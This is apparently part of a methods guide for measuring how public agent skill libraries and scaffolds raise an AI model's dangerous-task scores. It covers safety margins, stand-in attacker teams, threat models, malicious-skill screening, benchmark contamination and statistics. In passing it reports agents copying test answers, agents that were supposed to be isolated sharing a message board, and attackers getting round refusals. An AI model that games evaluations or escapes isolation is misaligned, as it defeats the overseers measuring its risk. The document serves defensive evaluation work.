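An evaluator who leaves out the library can compensate by acting before the score reaches the threshold. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. For instance, a developer could count a task as passed at a lower success rate, or take precautions after fewer passed tasks. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a task counted as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the model met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

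A 10% rule is less cautious than it looks when the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Much of the apparent margin therefore covers repeated attempts, which leaves less for better scaffolds and skills.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a developer may need a smaller buffer and less exhaustive testing if it monitors how people use the model and can block risky uses. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A developer can monitor and block uses only while the model runs on servers it controls.

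METR (2024) proposed a more detailed procedure in an example protocol for testing autonomous agents. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with tasks at each level taking about four times as long as those at the level below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the averages to get L. This gives a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

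Suppose an agent's success rates on the five easiest levels are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and it fails everything harder. L is then 3.34, and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. The evaluator next adjusts the horizon for later improvements, such as those from a set number of months of further elicitation, and compares the result with the threshold.

Because L is an exponent, adding a fixed number of points to the pass rates multiplies the horizon. If a library raised success by 10 points at each of two levels, L would rise by 0.2 and the horizon would grow by 32% (4^0.2 is about 1.32), to almost 2.3 hours. The same improvement would add more than two and a half hours to an eight-hour horizon.

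METR had rough estimates of the elicitation gap but didn't recommend a general adjustment for it. It did suggest that a model with a measured time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in scale. Today's leading models have horizons far longer than one hour, so they no longer meet this condition.

### A worked example

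Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards before a model's pass rate on a set of dangerous tasks could reach 50%. The evaluator's harness, without public skills, gives a score of 34%. The developer makes these assumptions:

- the current library would add 4 points
- the true score could be 3 points higher than the measured one by chance
- better public scaffolds and new skills will add 12 points a year, or 1 point a month
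- running a new test and acting on it takes one month

If r is the number of months between tests, the highest score that the developer should expect before it can act is

34 + 4 + 3 + 1 × (r + 1)

This comes to 48% with a test every six months, just under the threshold, and 54% with a yearly test, which is too high. The developer has a 9-point margin and needs one month to respond, so the longest acceptable interval between tests is about eight months. The next table shows how this interval changes with the assumptions.

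| What changes | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months |
| A test shows that the current library adds only 1 point | 11 months |
| Public improvements add 24 points a year | 3.5 months |
| The score without public skills is 42% | None: act now |

Measuring the library's effect can therefore be worth the effort. In the second row, the developer can wait three months longer if a test finds little uplift. If the agent already had the library during the original test, its score includes the current uplift, and the developer shouldn't add the 4 points again. The yearly allowance still has to cover skills that people publish later.

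The yearly gain of 12 points is invented, and it is the hardest number to estimate. The 8-point gain in METR's GPT-4 experiments is too uncertain to use as a rate. A developer could get a better figure by keeping an old model available and testing it every six months with the material that is public at the time. The old model's weights don't change, so if the tasks and budget also stay the same, any lasting rise in its score must come from outside the model.

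Scores also may not rise steadily by one point a month. If someone published a skill worth 10 points the day after the test, the projected score would immediately be 51%, and the developer wouldn't find out for six months. The developer should therefore test at fixed intervals and also test early after certain events, such as the release of a popular new skill that covers one of the tested tasks.

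### A stand-in for the attacker

An evaluator can try to outdo the real attackers instead of adding points to a score. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the term "bounding adversary" for a test team that is at least as dangerous as the attackers it represents. If such a team can't get harmful performance out of the model, the real attackers probably can't either.

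For example, a developer worried about lone terrorists might hire 100 full-time contractors to attack its model. The contractors would probably outnumber the terrorists who would try, and each would probably be more skilled. Comparing the labour and skill of the two groups is easier than predicting every prompt or scaffold.

The comparison between the testing team and attackers can fail when public scaffolds improve. A team that tests the model in March has to be as capable as attackers will be at any time until the next test. By September, attackers may have scaffolds and skills that thousands of other people have worked on. Redwood Research concludes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community.

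The proposed solution is to divide a changing deployment into short periods and repeat the test for each one. The contractors can then use everything published since the last test, which puts them level with the lone attackers again. This works only if they do use it, because a hundred experts without internet access may lack the one fact that an attacker can read on a forum. The developer must also be able to restrict the model if a new test goes badly, which it can't do if someone has stolen the weights.

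In crowdsourced elicitation, the developer offers prizes to outsiders who get the highest scores with their own scaffolds and skills. This partly tests what the wider community can do, since it brings in people with different habits and private tools, and the developer pays mainly for what works. But the most dangerous tasks are unsuitable for an open contest, people with the best methods may prefer to keep them secret, and the top score among many entrants will be partly due to luck. The developer can address the last problem by rerunning the winning setup on new tasks.

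The evaluation also needs a realistic budget. METR recommends spending at least twice as much on an agent's computation for each task as a person's labour on it would cost. An attacker can spend a fixed budget on more attempts or on improving the agent first. Suppose the budget covers 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the attacker instead spends half the budget on a better scaffold that raises the chance per attempt to 12%, the chance of at least one success in the remaining ten attempts is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%.

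If the same scaffold is available for free, the attacker can make all 20 attempts with it, and the chance of at least one success rises to 92%. For an attacker with little money, shared material is therefore worth more than the improvement in a single attempt, because it also saves the cost of development. An evaluator who gives both test conditions the same number of attempts will miss this saving. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt has no further consequences. Against a live target, a failed attack may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

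### Matching the assumption to the threat

The right level of access depends on the threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm and with what resources.

| Threat model | What to assume in the test | What to leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Casual misuse | A popular harness, ordinary search of the library and a few attempts | A modest margin and regular re-tests |
| Skilled misuse | Hand-picked skills, a tuned scaffold and a budget to match the attacker's | A larger margin for private tools, and early re-tests when methods improve |
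| Open weights | Everything above, plus fine-tuning | A margin for the model's whole period of use |
| Autonomous agents | Whatever the agent can reach and would choose to use, including memory and other agents | A new test whenever its tools, permissions or surroundings change |

Casual users mostly use what their agent finds, so the small gains from searching a public collection are the best guide to how much they will benefit. Testing with curated skills would overstate the risk from these users. The test should still allow retries, because a casual user can try again when something fails.

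A skilled attacker can test several skills on practice targets and combine the useful parts, so the test team should choose skills by hand and measure the result on fresh tasks. The team should also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since a skilled attacker may find a way around refusals.

Anyone can download and keep a model with open weights, so the developer can't withdraw it if later tests reveal a danger. Goemans and colleagues note that a safety case for such a system may need more foresight. In the worked example, the developer's one-month response time would no longer matter. The margin would have to cover years of better scaffolds, shared skills and fine-tuning, and a score of 34% would be far too close to a 50% threshold.

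Autonomous agents need a different test, because no person picks a skill for them. If an agent never looks for public material, the library adds nothing, even with unrestricted internet access. An agent that does look may find only what its permissions allow. Evaluators should test whether those limits hold, since the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from each other. If the concern is that someone steals the model and runs it as an autonomous agent, the assumptions for skilled misuse and open weights also apply.

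## Running an evaluation with a snapshot of public material

An evaluator who includes the community library has to freeze it, clean it, and choose how much of it each group of runs can access. The number of tasks matters as much as any of these choices, because the gains from public skills are small and an evaluator can't distinguish them from chance with too few tasks.

### Freezing a dated copy

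Nobody can repeat a test that used the live registry, because its contents keep changing. Xiong and Zhang (*After the Party*, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June, and that about 1,600 of the June listings had disappeared by mid-July. During their study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline, and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

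The evaluator should therefore save the files themselves rather than links to them. For each skill, the evaluator should save the whole folder, the version, publication date and download count, and any outside file the agent fetches when it follows the skill. Forum posts should be saved with their comments, since a correction may appear only in a reply. A cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, lets others confirm that they have the same copy.

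Which sites to copy depends on the threat model. A test of OpenClaw agents needs ClawHub, and a test of coding agents probably needs skills.sh and GitHub too. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) provides a copy of 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026, with passwords and keys blanked out. Using this copy saves weeks of work, but it lacks everything published since.

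### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes, but most duplicates aren't exact. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,470 public skills. Hashing identified 20,016 as redundant, while a detector that separately compared descriptions, instructions and code identified 81,427, leaving 56,043 distinct skills. Simple methods also removed relatively few skills in *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), where hashing and filters for very short and non-English files reduced 224,270 skills from two marketplaces to 175,891.

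The evaluator can delete exact copies, but should keep near-copies in the library that agents search. Real agents have to choose among them, and similar skills are hard to tell apart, so removing them would make the test too easy. An edited copy may also be better than the original. Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of the skills in the families of related skills they examined had a higher-quality variant. Grouping near-copies still helps anyone who has to read through the library.

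### Screening for malicious skills

Early on, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in its first audit, about 12%. A later Bitdefender scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700. By 31 May, according to Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's automated review had classed 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious, or 0.3%, and another 25,504 as suspicious.

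The three counts used different methods, so the fall from 12% to 0.3% doesn't measure how much safer the registry became. The audits are more consistent in showing that a small number of accounts published many of the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) confirmed 703 from 50 accounts. Once an evaluator has confirmed one malicious skill, everything else from the same account is worth checking.

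An automated scan won't find every malicious skill. The three scanners that ClawHub uses agreed on very little, with all three flagging only 0.69% of skills. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and flag any that needed a closer look, whether for malice or another serious concern. The best scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, and the worst caught 22%. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

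Screening in stages works better. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 98,380 skills from two other registries. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran these in isolated containers that held fake passwords, manually reviewed the 762 whose behavior warranted it, and confirmed 157 as malicious. An evaluator with less time could run a pilot first and review only the skills that agents open.

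It is better to delete only the skills confirmed as malicious and run the rest in a disposable container with no real credentials. Deleting every skill labelled suspicious would remove 38% of ClawHub, and the label often reflects how much a skill can do rather than what its author intended. A legitimate skill for testing a network's defences may well be labelled suspicious, and a cybersecurity evaluation needs skills of that kind.

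Skills by honest authors need the same containment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) screened all of ClawHub in March and confirmed that 315 skills had a coding mistake that could let outside text run commands on the user's machine (*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*).

### Searching for test answers

A public library may contain the answers to a public benchmark. An agent may have posted how it passed a task, or someone may have uploaded the benchmark's own skills, as happened with SkillsBench's flood task.

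The best measurements of this problem come from web search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the main agent opened pages containing the answer for about a quarter of the questions. It answered 98% of questions correctly when a page gave the answer without closely matching the question's wording, compared with 84% when its searches had only returned links to benchmark-related sites. The researchers estimate that contamination inflated overall scores by up to 4%. Nobody has measured whether a forum would inflate them more or less than the web does.

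Their detection methods also suit a frozen library:

1. Search for the benchmark's name, its task names and any unusual file names or numbers.
2. For each remaining file, measure the longest stretch of text it shares with a task's instructions.
3. Have a language model read the closest matches and judge whether they reveal the answer.

On one question set, Wang and colleagues' judge model caught 83% of the leaks that people had found and raised no false alarms. Because it missed some leaks, a person should also check the tasks with the largest gains. The evaluator should remove answers, solution write-ups and skills made for the test, but keep general skills on the subject, however helpful they are. Tasks that nobody had published by the snapshot date are the safest.

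Agents also need to stay off the live web during the test. Dong and colleagues allow connections only to the model's provider and to services that a task requires, such as a database of crystal structures. They log every request and exclude any run in which the agent tried to reach a blocked source. This rule could bias the result, because it removes more failures than successes if agents look for answers mainly when they are stuck. Evaluators who use it should report how many runs it removed in each condition.

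### Setting up the runs

The comparison needs three conditions, with the same tasks, tools and limits in each:

- **No library.** The agent has no skills, including any that come with the harness.
- **The agent's own search.** The agent can search the frozen library and decide what to open.
- **An expert's choice.** Someone who knows the field picks or combines skills within a stated budget, for example eight hours and 50 practice runs.

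Letting the agent search the snapshot itself represents casual users, and having an expert choose the material for it represents skilled attackers. The expert must practise on tasks that aren't in the test.

A simple search tool may be enough for the evaluation. *SkillSeek* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on SkillsBench tasks, using a pool of about 34,000 public skills that included the benchmark's own. Qwen3.5 scored 35.2% without skills and 42.0% with plain keyword search. It scored 44.2% when a second agent searched the pool and rewrote what it found, but that raised the cost from $27.41 to $51.30.

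Each method had only one run per task, so the 2.2-point difference means very little. What appears to be the same setup scored 40.9% in the main comparison and 36.0% in a follow-up test. However, keyword search found far fewer of the right skills in the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier. Where possible, the evaluator should use the search tool that people have, such as the registry's own, and add a stronger one if the budget allows.

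For the main result, the evaluator should turn memory off and carry no history or cache from one run to the next. The evaluator can then test memory on a sample of tasks. With memory on, one task can affect the next, so the agent should work through the tasks in a fixed order, and the evaluator should repeat the whole sequence several times, starting each time with an empty memory.

Each model should also run in at least two harnesses, since the same skills may help more in one than in the other. Within a harness, all other settings should match across conditions. When Li and colleagues tested skills that agents had written for themselves, Claude Code ran at a higher effort setting than it did without skills.

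Running each of the 87 tasks three times in two harnesses and under three conditions takes 1,566 runs. GPT-5.5 cost about $3.00 per run in Codex and $1.70 in OpenHands on SkillsBench, so the test would cost roughly $3,700. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $14 to $23 per run in OpenHands, which would make the same test several times more expensive.

### How small a gain the test can detect

If an agent fails a task three times because it lacks a particular fact, the second and third failures add almost no information, since the missing fact made them predictable. Three runs of one task are therefore weaker evidence than single runs of three different tasks.

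The margins of error in SkillsBench don't account for this. Li and colleagues treat the 261 runs in each condition as independent, which gives a pass rate of 34% a margin of about 6 points either way. If the runs of each task either all passed or all failed, there would be only 87 independent results, and the margin would be about 10 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. Adding models or harnesses doesn't solve the problem, because they all attempt the same 87 tasks.

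For the uplift, the standard error is approximately

SE = √[(s² + 2v/R) / T]

T is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task in each condition. v is the variance of a single run's result. For a task with pass rate p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the agent passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. s is the standard deviation of the true uplift across tasks.

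The values of v and s have to come from a pilot or from earlier tests. In SkillsBench, the gap between the ten tasks that improved most and the rest already implies an s of at least 0.18. With s = 0.20 and an average v of 0.12, 87 tasks with three runs each give

SE = √[(0.04 + 0.08) / 87] = 0.037, or 3.7 points

A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift at the usual 5% significance level if the true uplift is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 10.4 points. It would easily detect the average gain from curated skills, but would usually miss the 3 or 4 points that Claude Opus 4.6 gained from searching a public collection.

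| Runs per task in each condition | Smallest uplift that 87 tasks can reliably detect | Tasks needed to detect 3 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 pp | about 2,440 |
| 3 | 10.4 pp | about 1,050 |
| 10 | 7.6 pp | about 560 |
| 100 | 6.2 pp | about 370 |

With 87 tasks, even 100 runs per task wouldn't be enough to detect a 3-point uplift, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. An evaluator who cares only about those 87 tasks can leave s out of the formula and would then need about 24 runs per task. That might suit a test built around a few specific attacks, but most evaluators want to draw conclusions about tasks they didn't test.

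If small library effects vary less between tasks, fewer tasks would be enough. With s = 0.10, detecting a 3-point uplift would take about 780 tasks with three runs each. Writing that many good tasks is harder than running them. SkillsBench accepted 87 of the 400 submissions it received from 142 contributors.

An evaluation needs fewer runs if it concentrates on tasks for which the library has relevant material. Suppose one task in five is relevant, and the library raises the pass rate by 15 points on those tasks and has no effect on the rest. The average uplift across all tasks is 3 points, but the evaluator can detect the 15-point effect with about 42 relevant tasks. The evaluator can estimate the share of relevant tasks without any agent runs, by comparing task descriptions with the library. The evaluator has to decide which tasks are relevant before seeing any results. They should also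 run a sample of the other tasks, since irrelevant skills can mislead an agent.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the library is harmless. If the measured uplift is 4 points with a standard error of 3.7, the 95% interval runs from −3 to 11 points. An evaluator setting a safety margin should pay most attention to the upper end of that interval.

The evaluator can calculate the interval by redrawing tasks at random, as Dong and colleagues plan to do. Using the same redrawn tasks for every condition keeps the comparison paired.

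### Signs that the test went wrong

An average can look reasonable when the runs behind it have gone wrong, so the evaluator needs to keep full logs and check them for these problems.

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents never open the skills | The logs show few skill files opened, and scores barely change | Add runs that tell the agent to use the library |
| A skill recommends a method that is too slow | Timeouts rise on a few tasks when the library is available | Rerun those tasks with a longer limit in every condition |
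| The gain depends on one harness | The uplift disappears in the second harness | Check whether the skill only fixed a setup problem in the first |
| The agent copied an answer | It drops its own approach right after opening a page or file | Remove the source and rerun the task |
| The baseline had skills | Skill names appear in the logs of runs without the library | Remove the skills and rerun the baseline |

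When agents leave skills unopened, low uplift can still be a real finding. If they ignore the library when searching for themselves, casual users probably won't gain much from it either. But if they ignore skills that an expert chose for them, the test hasn't measured what those skills can do. Opening rates vary widely even with curated skills. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 in Codex opened a task's skills in 99% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 46%.

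The evaluator should compare timeouts task by task, not just in total. Timeouts ended about 1.3% of SkillsBench runs without skills and 1.5% with them, but even with such a small overall difference, a slow method could still cause many of the runs on one or two tasks to time out.

Copied answers are easiest to spot on hard tasks. In the medical tests, once the agent had retrieved an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time, however hard the question. If an agent suddenly does as well on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, it is worth checking whether it copied the answers.

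A difference in uplift between two harnesses needs more caution because, with 87 tasks and three runs each, it can easily reach 8 points by chance. The evaluator should look for a cause in the logs before concluding that the gain is specific to one harness.

### What to report

Published evaluations often leave out basic details about how they were run. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the papers with full text, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

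Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting model versions and test settings. A test with a library should also give:

- the snapshot date, the sites copied, the number of skills, and what the evaluator removed
- the versions of the model and each harness, and the reasoning setting
- the search method, and whether the agent had instructions to use the library
- the limits on time, tokens and attempts, and the expert's budget
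- the pass rate in each condition, and the uplift with its 95% interval
- the number of tasks and runs, and how many runs the evaluator excluded and why
- how often agents opened a skill
- the result for every task, or at least the best and worst

The tasks where skills help most and least matter because the average gain may be far from both. In SkillsBench, skills raised the pass rate on a cache-replay task from 1.9% to 94.4% and lowered it by 7.4 points on the exam-scheduling task. If the cache task had been dangerous, the average gain would have hidden the most important result.

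The report should present the scores in two tracks. One uses a fixed harness and no library, to compare models over time. The other allows the dated library and the best setup the evaluator could build, to estimate what users can do now.

A short statement can cover the main points, as in this example with invented numbers: "In Codex, the model passed 34% of 87 tasks without public skills and 38% when it could search a copy of ClawHub from 1 December 2026. The uplift was 4 points (95% interval −3 to 11). With skills that an expert chose in eight hours, it passed 45%." Readers can see that the agent's own search may have added nothing, that a skilled user could probably do better, and that the figures will need updating as the library changes.
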